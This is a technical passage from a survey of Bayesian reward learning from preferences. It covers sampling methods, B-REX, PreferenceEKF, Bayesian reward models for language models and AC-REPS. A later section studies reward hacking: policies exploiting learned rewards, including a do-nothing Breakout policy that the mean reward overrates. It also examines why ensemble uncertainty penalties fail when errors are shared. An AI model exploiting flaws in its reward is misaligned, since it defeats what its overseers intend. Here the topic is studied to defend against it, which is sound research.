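If w and v both follow the prior, so does w′, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The sampler therefore only has to check the likelihood. It needs no step size and no gradient, which the step function could not usefully supply. Wirth and colleagues discard the first 100,000 samples, because these still depend on the starting point, and keep the next 100,000. The designer still has to choose the prior variance and the slope m, both of which Wirth and colleagues tuned by hand on the preference tasks themselves.

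### The most likely sample or the mean

A reinforcement learner needs one utility function to optimise, so Wirth and colleagues test two ways of getting one from the samples. They use either the most likely sample, which they label maximum likelihood, or the average of all the samples. In their later survey, they describe maximum likelihood as the more optimistic choice because it disregards the uncertainty.

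In high dimensions, the most likely sample approximates the MAP estimate poorly. One of the 2016 tasks, swinging up a pendulum, has 700 features and about 40 comparisons. Each comparison constrains w along one direction, so the posterior is identical to the prior in at least 650 directions. The true MAP estimate and the true mean are both zero in those directions. Any single sample has a random value in each of them, and picking the most likely of 100,000 samples barely reduces this noise, whereas averaging the samples removes most of it. A difference in performance between the most likely sample and the average is therefore weak evidence about MAP estimation, because it is partly due to the extra noise in the single sample.

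In the tray example, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate lead to the same behaviour. Under the logistic likelihood, the posterior mean is about (0.65, 0.65), which is slightly longer than the MAP estimate but points in the same direction, so the difference doesn't affect a robot that only maximises utility.

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean can also disagree. Suppose the posterior contains only three candidates, all inside the cone: (3, 2) with probability 0.4, and (2, 3) and (3, 5) with probability 0.3 each. The MAP estimate is (3, 2), under which the robot would give up a unit of smoothness for a unit of speed. The mean is (2.7, 3.2), under which it would not. The mean also depends on how the method fixes the scale of w, because longer vectors such as (3, 5) have more influence on it.

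### Expected return depends only on the mean

For a robot that wants the highest expected return, the mean is the right summary. Take a fixed policy π, a linear utility and a known transition rule. The policy's return under weights w is w·ψ(π), where ψ(π) is its expected feature sum. This sum depends on the policy and the environment but not on w, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[w·ψ(π)] = E[w]·ψ(π)

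The right side is the policy's return under the posterior-mean utility. Since the equality holds for every policy, the policy that is best on average over the posterior is also the best policy for the mean utility. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore rank all policies identically, even if one is a hundred times wider. If the utility is not linear in its parameters, the argument still works when we average the utility functions, but the average function may not be the function with average parameters.

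A posterior can therefore change behaviour in two ways. Its mean can point in a different direction from the point estimate, or the learner can use its spread for something other than computing expected return, such as exploration or caution.

The bystander feature never varied in the data, so under the prior N(0, I) its weight has a posterior mean of zero and a variance of 1. Because the mean is zero, a robot that maximises expected return is no more careful than one that uses the SVM's estimate. But a robot that judged each policy by the 5% quantile of its return, the value that the return has only a 5% chance of falling below, would mark down any path whose effect on bystanders it could not predict.

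The spread also affects how much an answer could help. Under the Gaussian approximation, the utility of trading one unit of smoothness for one of speed has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.81. A robot that must decide now expects to gain nothing either way. If it could first learn the person's true weights, it would trade only when doing so helps, and would gain 0.32 on average. Methods that choose queries by expected information aim for a related benefit.

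Predicted answers also depend on the posterior's spread, because the logistic function is curved. If two trajectories differ only in that one has four extra units of speed, the MAP weights give a probability of 0.91 that the person will choose the faster one. Averaging the prediction over the Gaussian approximation gives about 0.77, so two methods with the same policy can differ in calibration.

### From demonstrations to policies

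Researchers first applied Bayesian inference over rewards to demonstrations. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on the demonstrator's reward function and inverse temperature. Their sampler proposes a reward function and a temperature from the prior, computes the policy they imply, and accepts or rejects the proposal based on how well it explains the observed actions. They found 10,000 samples sufficient in random decision processes and small mazes, where solving for the optimal policy takes little compute. In larger environments this step is the bottleneck, because the sampler must solve a new reinforcement learning problem for every proposal.

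Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, moved to comparisons and did away with the utility function. They put the posterior over the parameters of a policy. The model assumes that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. If d is the expected distance between a trajectory and the target policy's own behaviour, then

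P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ([d(τ₂) − d(τ₁)] / σᵣ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and σᵣ measures the noise in the answers. The prior is Gaussian. The sampler, Hybrid Monte Carlo, follows the gradient of the posterior towards probable policies, and estimating d and its gradient requires a simulator that can run any candidate policy.

Wilson and colleagues tested this method on four standard control tasks with policies of 12 to 100 parameters. It learned the target policy in all four, even with randomly chosen queries. In the acrobot task, which involves swinging up a two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough. However, a program answered the queries using the same response model that the learner assumed. The results show that the sampler can recover a policy when that model is right, but the experiments didn't test whether people compare trajectories this way.

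The weak point of Wilson and colleagues' method is its distance function, which sums state and action differences step by step. Wirth and colleagues object in their survey that such distances are hard to use in high-dimensional state spaces and hard to define for discrete ones. The result about the mean also does not carry over to policy parameters, because a policy's return is not linear in them. If one good policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may hit it. Wilson and colleagues therefore used the sample with the highest posterior density. Another advantage of a posterior over utilities is that it can still apply after the environment changes, since a new transition rule changes which policy is best but not what the person wants.

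### Fixed features from a neural network

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, brought the posterior over utilities to Atari games, where the input is an image. Their method, B-REX, combines a neural network with a linear utility:

1. Train a reward network on the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen part turns each screen into 65 features, and the last layer is the weight vector w.
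3. Add up the features along each recorded trajectory and store the sums.
4. Sample w from the posterior, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood and a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to 1.

With the sums stored, evaluating a candidate w takes one dot product per trajectory. Brown and Niekum generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training for one sample, because it has to learn a policy for each candidate reward.

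They gave the method 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, labelled every pair by the true score, and trained policies on the MAP reward and on the mean reward. They compared the results with those of T-REX, the point-estimate method that supplied the frozen features.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 3,336 |
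| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,033 |

MAP beat the mean in four games out of five, though by only three points in Space Invaders. The mean beat T-REX in three games, and MAP beat T-REX in two. These results are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. Each score is an average over 30 runs of a trained policy, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The T-REX scores come from an earlier paper, and T-REX passed its rewards through a sigmoid before training the policy, while B-REX did not.

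The Breakout results show a further problem. Brown and Niekum used the posterior samples to evaluate seven policies: four checkpoints (A to D) of a policy trained on the true score, the two policies trained on the learned rewards, and a "No-Op" policy that never releases the ball and so never scores.

| Policy | Mean return under the posterior | 5% quantile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
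| B | 7.4 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| C | 12.4 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on mean reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on MAP reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| No-Op | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 |

Because the utility is linear, the second column is also each policy's return under the mean reward. The policy trained on that reward earned 88, while doing nothing for 99,994 steps would have earned 6,256. Doing nothing also earned more than twice as much per step. Training fell far short of the best policy for its own objective, and optimising the same reward better could have led to a score of zero. The comparison between MAP and mean therefore partly reflects where two imperfect training runs happened to stop.

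The 5% quantile puts all seven policies in the correct order, with No-Op last, because it accounts for the spread of the posterior, whereas the mean rates No-Op too highly. Brown and Niekum report that the posterior ranked policies less reliably in some of the other games, and suspect that the frozen features had overfitted the rankings. The method also uses the same comparisons twice, first to learn the features and then to infer w, and ignores uncertainty in the features. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, train the features on self-supervised tasks so that they do not depend on the preference labels alone, but still sample only the last layer. Other methods try to remove this restriction by approximating a posterior over the whole network.

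### How much the prior decides

Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, but the differences between their feature vectors span at most 11 of the 65 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, at least 54, the answers provide no direct information about w, and B-REX's posterior reflects the prior and the constraint on the size of w. The return of a policy as unusual as No-Op probably depends on those dimensions, which would help explain why it is so uncertain.

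The prior matters even in the two-dimensional tray example. Changing its variance gives the following results:

| Prior variance | MAP estimate | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Predicted probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 1 | (0.59, 0.59) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | (1.76, 1.76) | 3.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The direction of the estimate, and therefore the robot's behaviour, is the same under every prior, but the predicted probabilities range from almost 0.5 to almost 1. The narrowest prior gives the smallest posterior variances even though the learner has learned almost nothing from the answers, so a small posterior variance is informative only when compared with the prior variance.

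The direction stays fixed because the example is symmetric and the prior treats both features alike. Changing the units of one feature can change the direction. If we record smoothness in units a tenth of the size and keep the prior N(0, I), we allow much larger weights on smoothness. In the original units, the MAP estimate becomes (0.79, 1.24). It still satisfies all three comparisons, unlike the linear program's answer after the same change, but the robot now refuses to trade one unit of smoothness for one of speed, whereas before it was indifferent. Standardising the features before choosing the prior removes this dependence on units, but it is also a decision about which weights are plausible.

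Many researchers try to use neutral priors. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses an uninformative prior in its experiments and notes that the prior could instead incorporate domain knowledge or demonstrations. Both uninformative and informative priors can do harm. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared their method with an earlier Bayesian one, the earlier method barely improved on its starting point. They believed its very restrictive prior was the cause but did not test this separately.

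Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, start with a uniform distribution over weight vectors of length at most 1, update it with a few demonstrations, and use the result as the prior for comparisons. They argue that a demonstration carries more information than a single comparison but is less accurate, since people struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints. They therefore use demonstrations to narrow the search and comparisons to refine it. In simulation, the full method needed fewer queries than a standard preference-based learner, but it also uses the demonstration as an option in the queries, so this result does not isolate the effect of the prior.

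Their update multiplies the density by exp(β w·Φ), where Φ is the demonstration's feature sum. This omits a normalising term that depends on w and accounts for the other trajectories the demonstrator could have shown. Without it, a feature with a large total on every possible trajectory receives a high weight, even though the demonstrator could not avoid it. Comparisons can't correct this error if the feature has the same total in both trajectories of every pair.

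## Bayesian uncertainty in neural utility models

B-REX treats the features below the last layer of its network as certain. A posterior over all the weights would also account for errors in those features, but sampling from it accurately takes too much computation for most networks. Researchers therefore approximate it, and each approximation leaves out some of the uncertainty.

### Why exact sampling fails

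A linear utility lets the learner reuse stored feature sums for every candidate w. In a neural network, however, changing an early layer changes the features, so the learner has to run the network again on every step for each candidate. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, 68 comparisons, each between two 50-step segments, require 6,800 network evaluations per candidate.

Evaluating one small network takes little compute, but a sampler must evaluate a great many candidates to explore a space with thousands of dimensions. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. Even a normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries, and the number of entries grows with the square of the parameter count.

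The posterior also has many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight vector but not the utility function, so every peak has a huge number of copies. These copies are harmless because they all make the same predictions. But other peaks can belong to networks that fit the answers equally well yet make different predictions for new trajectories, and a sampler that moves in small steps may stay near one peak for its entire run. Elliptical slice sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Zhou and Biyik call MCMC the gold standard for approximating a posterior, but say it is very difficult to scale to large models.

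The average of two weight vectors that each fit the preference answers well may fit none of those answers, so methods average the utilities that the sampled networks assign rather than their weights.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a network predicts that the person will pick each of two trajectories with probability 0.5. The person may find them equally good, in which case the prediction is correct and more data will not change it. Or the network may have had too little data to tell. Statisticians call randomness in the answers aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

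Let p be the probability of a given answer under one candidate utility. Averaging over the posterior splits the variance of the answer into two parts:

Var(answer) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the noise that would remain if we knew the utility exactly. Var(p) measures how much the plausible utilities disagree, and it shrinks as we collect more answers. If every sampled network gives p = 0.5, the noise is 0.25 and the disagreement is zero. If half of them give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the noise is only 0.01 and the disagreement is 0.24. We would learn almost nothing about the utility from another answer in the first case, whereas in the second we would learn which half of the networks is right.

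A point estimate gives a single preference probability p for each comparison, so it can represent noise in the responses but not uncertainty about the utility. A posterior can represent both, but how it divides them depends on the assumed response model. For instance, if the learner sets β too high, it will fit the utility to careless mistakes instead of treating them as noise.

### Ensembles and dropout

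An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same comparisons, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. The learner treats the networks as posterior samples, and Christiano and colleagues used such an ensemble to choose queries. Each network must be trained and stored separately, and all of them need further training when new answers arrive. An advantage is that networks with different starting weights can reach different peaks of the posterior.

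However, random starting weights are not a prior, so the spread of an ensemble has no guaranteed relation to the posterior. In the tray example with a linear utility and a Gaussian penalty, the training objective has a single maximum, so every member ends up at (0.59, 0.59). The ensemble therefore has no spread, yet the posterior has a variance of 0.33 along the trade-off between speed and smoothness. Neural ensembles spread out only because their training problem has many solutions.

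Dropout needs only one network. The program randomly switches off a fraction of the network during training (30% in the experiments of Zhou and Biyik) and continues to do so at prediction time. Each random mask gives a slightly different utility function, which serves as a sample. This takes little computation, but the designer chooses the dropout rate, and collecting more answers doesn't make the masks less random. The spread of the samples shrinks only if training happens to make the network insensitive to the masks. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

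### Laplace and variational approximations

The Laplace approximation applies the curvature calculation from the tray example to a trained network. It assumes the posterior is bell-shaped around a single peak, so it misses networks that explain the answers in a different way. For large networks the curvature matrix is too big to store, and a common remedy is to compute it for the last layer only, which, as in B-REX, leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

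Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The designer picks a family of distributions q that are easy to sample from, and training finds the member that maximises

E_q[log likelihood] − KL(q‖prior)

This quantity is called the evidence lower bound. The expectation is higher when samples from q explain the answers well, and the KL term penalises a q that is far from the prior. If the family contained the exact posterior, maximising the bound would recover it. Training takes about as long as for an ordinary network, but the family limits how closely q can match the posterior. If the posterior has several peaks, a simple q usually fits only one of them and understates the uncertainty.

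### Filtering in a subspace

PreferenceEKF, the method of Zhou and Biyik, tracks a normal distribution over a few hundred directions in the space of weights. It relies on evidence that networks have far more weights than they need, so that good solutions exist in much smaller subspaces. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps of stochastic gradient descent. Discard the first 20 versions of the weights and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
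2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular axes for a set of vectors, to these 200 versions. The 200 axes form the columns of a matrix A. With θ* as the final trained weights, every candidate network now has the form θ = θ* + Az, where z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Start with a normal distribution over z with mean μ = 0 and covariance Σ = 0.07 I.
4. After each answer, update μ and Σ with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements.
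5. To use the posterior, sample values of z, convert each one to a full network, and average or compare their predictions.

The covariance of z has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million. For the update in step 4, let y be 1 if the person chose the first trajectory and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of y = 1. Let g be the gradient of the utility difference with respect to z, and h = p(1 − p)g, with β = 1 for simplicity. Then:

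S = hᵀΣh + V
K = Σh / S
μ ← μ + K(y − p)
Σ ← Σ − S K Kᵀ

The filter approximates the logistic function with a straight line at the current estimate and treats the answer as a measurement with Gaussian noise of variance V = 0.07. The gain, K, determines how far a surprising answer moves the estimate. Before each update, the method adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction so that the estimate never becomes completely fixed. The program recomputes the line five times per answer, each time around the improved estimate.

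The Gaussian noise is a real departure from Bradley-Terry. An answer that could go either way has a variance of 0.25 under Bradley-Terry, more than three times V, so the filter learns too much from such answers. The effect is visible in the tray example after comparison 1, with the prior N(0, I):

| Method | Estimate of w | Predicted probability of answer 1 | Variance along Δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
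| MAP with Laplace | (0.47, −0.24) | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Filter, one pass | (0.65, −0.33) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Filter, five passes | (0.65, −0.32) | 0.83 | 0.42 |

Recomputing the line removes most of the excess confidence in the variance, but not in the estimate. By contrast, the estimate can move too little when a confident prediction is wrong. If the filter gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and the person gives the other one, p(1 − p) is only 0.01, and the estimate moves about a seventh as far as one gradient step on the logistic likelihood, scaled by the same Σ, would move it. This limits the effect of accidental answers, but it also slows the correction of confident mistakes.

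The filter processes each answer once, so the computation per answer does not grow with the number of answers. However, it never revisits an early approximation, and the result can depend on the order of the questions. The posterior also has no spread outside the subspace, and training on eight comparisons does not guarantee that the subspace includes the changes needed to fit later answers. Zhou and Biyik also tested a random matrix in place of A. On the one task where they compared the two, the decomposition worked well in small subspaces, and the random matrix matched or outperformed it as the dimension grew.

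Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all of the noise settings. With a wide prior and a small V, accuracy rose for a few queries and then steadily declined. With a narrow prior and a large V, the method barely learned.

### How PreferenceEKF performed

The main experiments use 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and maze navigation. For each dataset, a program drew pairs of 50-step segments and picked the preferred segment in each pair using the Bradley-Terry model with β = 7 and the true reward. About 5 to 15% of these answers were wrong. Every method received the eight warm-up comparisons and then 60 more, chosen either at random or for their expected information about the utility. Zhou and Biyik repeated each run with 12 random seeds and tested the predictions on 3,000 held-out comparisons.

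The four baselines were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the full network, and MCMC on the last layer only. The table gives differences in test log-likelihood, averaged over learning. The second column shows the lead for versions that selected their own queries.

| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead over it | Its gain from choosing queries |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
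| Ensemble | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |
| Laplace | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three baselines but only matched last-layer MCMC. It did about as well with random queries as with chosen ones, so its advantage in these tests comes almost entirely from how it learns from answers. The ensemble had five members while the other methods drew 100 samples, but PreferenceEKF stayed ahead when every method used five, so the number of samples does not explain its advantage.

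In a separate scaling test with three seeds, PreferenceEKF reached a log-likelihood of −0.22 with five samples, compared with −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. Dropout did worse than guessing 50% every time, which would score −0.69. The ensemble improved to −0.31 with 100 members, but this required training 100 networks.

The gap in speed was much larger. With chosen queries, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the ensemble roughly five times as long, the Laplace method 355 minutes and last-layer MCMC 780 minutes. Much of this gap arises because the baselines retrained on all past answers after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik cut the baselines' training to match PreferenceEKF's compute budget, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to converge. Last-layer MCMC still learned well but remained slower.

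The evidence on calibration is more limited. On one walking task with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error, but the ensemble with chosen queries had a lower Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Across all tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated.

None of this improved the behaviour of the trained policies. Zhou and Biyik labelled the datasets with the average utility of the sampled networks and trained policies on them with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded data alone. All the methods with chosen queries led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. This is a weak test of a posterior for two reasons. Averaging the samples discards their spread before policy training, and when a dataset contains mostly expert behaviour, algorithms of this kind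 largely reproduce that behaviour regardless of the reward.

V-D4RL uses images in place of the simulated robot's state. Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned an image network pretrained on photographs, using 150 comparisons, and then froze it. They applied the extended Kalman filter only to the layers on top, in a random 500-dimensional subspace. Over three tasks with five seeds each, PreferenceEKF performed on par with the ensemble and better than dropout. Zhou and Biyik left out Laplace and last-layer MCMC for lack of compute.

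When crowdsourced annotators answered the queries, no method predicted their preferences well, and choosing queries did not help any method. Zhou and Biyik suspect, but did not test, that the annotators wanted different things, which a posterior with a single peak cannot represent. A model that assumes a single person has to wrongly treat disagreement between people as either noise in one person's answers or uncertainty about one utility.

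### Bayesian reward models for language

Developers of language models call the learned utility function a reward model. It scores responses to a prompt instead of trajectories.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds a last-layer Laplace approximation to a neural reward model. The method computes the exact curvature for about 512 weights and uses the resulting posterior to choose which responses to compare. The reward model is based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a larger reward model labels the comparisons in place of a person.

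With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, Cercola and colleagues' best setting reached a test accuracy of 0.597, against 0.561 for a baseline that picks pairs at random. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the figures were 0.635 and 0.549. The baseline did worse with 2.5 times as much data, which suggests that chance accounts for part of the gap. The reported setting was also the best of five, selected by test accuracy. In the larger experiment, that setting drew the first response from the posterior but ignored posterior variance when choosing the second. Without a baseline that uses the same selection rule on a point estimate, we can't tell how much the posterior contributed.

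*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference and also changes the form of the utility. Its model, BNRM, scores a response as θ·Φ, where θ lists how strongly each of 1,024 factors is present in that response and Φ gives each factor a weight that all responses share. Neither can have negative entries, and priors push most entries towards zero. This is meant to make the model score each response with a few distinct factors and drop the misleading ones. The language model outputs a distribution over θ for each response, and training also learns a distribution over Φ.

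Duan and colleagues interpret the spread of θ as noise in human preferences and the spread of Φ as ignorance about the utility. The training objective supports only the second interpretation. It averages the likelihood over comparisons and multiplies both KL terms by 0.00001. All comparisons share Φ, so with 40,000 comparisons Bayes' rule would require a factor of 1/40,000 for its KL term, and the chosen value is of the right order. But each response has its own θ, whose KL term should have a factor close to 1. The prior on θ is therefore about 100,000 times too weak, and the spread of θ is not that of a posterior in the usual sense.

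BNRM still predicts preferences better than the other methods on most tests. The table shows percentage accuracy for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, after training on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. InfoRM is meant to filter irrelevant information out of the features.

| Test set | Bradley-Terry | Ensemble of three | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
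| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

When Duan and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the gain over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench was 6.5 points. On a strong model with 8 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.5 points, from 93.1 to 93.6.

It is less clear that Bayesian inference produced these gains. BNRM trained with a learning rate five times that of the baselines in the table. The baselines' lower learning rate alone probably does not explain the gap, since plain Bradley-Terry reached only 72.1% on Unified-Feedback with ten times the data. But cutting the weight of the KL terms by a further factor of ten left accuracy on RewardBench at 72.7%. The non-negative factors and the noise during training may therefore matter more than the priors.

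Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a posterior on the preference probability. For each pair of responses, the model outputs a mean μ and a concentration τ, which define a Beta distribution over the probability that the person prefers one response to the other. This seems to separate noise in the person's choices from ignorance about their preference. When the mean is 0.5, a high τ means the person is known to be torn, while a low τ means their preference is unknown.

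A single answer per pair cannot teach the model this difference, however, because the probability of one answer depends only on μ. The training objective fills the gap. The model's input includes N example comparisons that show what the person wants, and Hong and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior the best outputs for a pair are

τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 1, the target for μ is 0.67 for one example and 0.94 for sixteen. The benefit is that the ideal utility difference stays finite even on separable data. But the target for τ depends only on the number of examples, so a high τ is weak evidence that the model knows much about the pair in question. Additional examples did raise accuracy on RM-Bench, another test set of comparisons, from 60.5% to 70.8%, which shows that the model adapts to them.

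### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

When a policy exploits errors that inflate the learned utility, researchers speak of reward hacking or over-optimisation. One proposed defence, similar in spirit to the pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

penalised utility = average over samples − k × standard deviation over samples

The penalty helps if the sampled networks give different scores wherever their average is wrong. Suppose each network's error for some behaviour is b + eₘ, where b is common to all the networks and eₘ is specific to network m. Averaging many networks removes the individual errors but leaves b, and the standard deviation measures only the individual errors. If b = 3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a penalty of k = 2 standard deviations subtracts 1 from a score that is 3 too high, leaving it 2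 too high.

Networks with the same architecture and training data are likely to make the same errors. In the Feeding task of Tien and colleagues, the network learned to reward a spoon that moved past the mouth. Five such networks trained on the same trajectories could easily have agreed on this mistake. Optimising a policy for the penalised score makes the problem worse, because it favours behaviour where the networks are wrong in the same way.

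The same caution applies to samples from a posterior. Samples in PreferenceEKF all share θ* and the subspace, and those in a last-layer method all share the features. Agreement among a hundred such samples is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent estimates. Making the members more diverse reduces their common error only if it changes what they learn from the data, for example through different pretraining or different comparisons.

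Evidence that penalties work in practice is mixed. The 5% quantile in B-REX exposed the do-nothing policy in Breakout, but Brown and Niekum used it only to evaluate finished policies, not to train them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking in language models but do not eliminate it. Zhou and Biyik leave it to future work to use their posterior against reward hacking.

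BNRM has no explicit penalty, but Duan and colleagues tested whether optimisation exploits it less than a Bradley-Terry model. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated up to 405 responses and kept the one with the highest learned score. A separate "gold" reward model then scored the selected responses in place of human judges. With Gemma-2-2B, the Bradley-Terry model's own scores rose the most as the number of responses grew, but its selections had the lowest gold scores. BNRM's selections had the highest. The gold model's name indicates that it was trained on Unified-Feedback, the dataset also used to train the models under test. It may therefore share some of their errors, which this test would not detect.

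A test of length bias avoids that problem. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. BNRM's scores depended less on length, with a correlation of 0.123 compared with 0.488 for Bradley-Terry. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at about 36% compared with 33.6%, and both are worse than guessing.

Duan and colleagues also trained two policies against BNRM and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report that average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 62.83% to 74.98%, but the eight scores they list for the original model average 67.5%. The gain is therefore about 7.5 points, almost 5 of which come from a single trivia benchmark. For the other policy, the listed scores imply a gain of only 0.2 points, and four of the five rival methods did better.

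Human judgements give more direct evidence. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the tuned and original Llama models, and on average preferred the tuned model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%. This small sample suggests that optimising BNRM improved the responses. It does not indicate whether a point estimate would have done worse, because the experts did not compare the tuned model with one trained using an ordinary reward model.

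## Entropy in the policy update: how it changes exploration

Making a policy more random changes which trajectories are available to compare, but not the utility function that a learner infers from a fixed set of comparisons. A person's answer to a query depends on the two trajectories and the true utility weights w. The probability that the policy would produce those trajectories does not depend on w, so it is a constant factor in the likelihood and does not affect the estimate. The one indirect exception is in continuous tasks, where Wirth and colleagues centre their features on states and actions that the learner has already visited, so exploration also affects the features.

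Less varied behaviour can make comparisons much less informative. In the tray example, comparison 1 had a feature difference of (2, −1) and added 1.03 to the curvature of the log posterior along the trade-off between speed and smoothness. If the robot had varied its behaviour half as much, the difference might have been (1, −0.5), and the same answer would have added only about 0.28, because the information in an answer grows roughly with the square of the feature difference when that difference is small. The answer would also have been less reliable, since under the Bradley-Terry model people make more mistakes when two trajectories are nearly equal in utility.

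### Deriving AC-REPS

Wirth and colleagues wanted to control directly how fast the policy loses variety in its actions. Their algorithm, actor-critic relative entropy policy search (AC-REPS), builds on a method that Peters, Mülling and Altun published in 2010. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good each action is.

The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted utility that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy from then on. This function satisfies

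Q(s, a) = u(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The program rescores every recorded transition with the current w, draws a′ from the current policy, and fits a linear Q by least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), a form of regression. Transitions recorded under old policies remain usable because a′ is always a fresh draw. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, draws four next actions for each transition because a single one gives a poor approximation.

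The next step decides how often the robot should take each action. Let q(s, a) be the frequency with which the current policy visits state s and takes action a there, and let p(s, a) be the new frequency. The program solves

maximise Σ p(s, a) Q(s, a)
subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ ε, Σ p(s, a) φ(s) = φ̂ and Σ p(s, a) = 1

where φ̂ is the average feature vector of the visited states. Without the constraint on φ̂, the program could raise the expected value by putting more probability on good states, although the update can only choose actions. Matching the frequency of every single state is impractical in a continuous space, so AC-REPS matches only the average features.

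To solve this, we give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier: η for the KL bound, the vector v for the features and λ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to p(s, a) to zero gives

Q(s, a) − v·φ(s) − λ − η (log[p(s, a)/q(s, a)] + 1) = 0

and therefore

p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/η), with V(s) = v·φ(s)

The new policy is the old one, reweighted towards actions with high values. V(s) is a baseline for each state, and η works as a temperature: the smaller it is, the more strongly the weights favour the best actions. To find η and v, the program puts the solution back into the problem and minimises the resulting dual function, estimated from N samples:

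g(η, v) = εη + v·φ̂ + η log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp((Qᵢ − v·φ(sᵢ))/η)]

At the minimum, the KL divergence equals ε unless even the greediest policy is within the bound. The designer therefore chooses how far the policy may move, and the program computes the temperature.

These weights exist only for states and actions in the data, whereas the robot needs a policy for every state. AC-REPS fits a new policy π̃ by weighted maximum likelihood:

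maximise Σᵢ exp((Qᵢ − V(sᵢ))/η) log π̃(aᵢ|sᵢ)

For continuous actions, Wirth and colleagues fit the policy with a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model that also gives a spread around each prediction. With a few discrete actions, they include every action in every visited state and multiply its weight by the old policy's probability, so actions count even if the robot did not take them. The bound applies to the weights and not to the fitted policy, which can be further from the old policy if the fit is poor.

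### Bonus, bound and penalty

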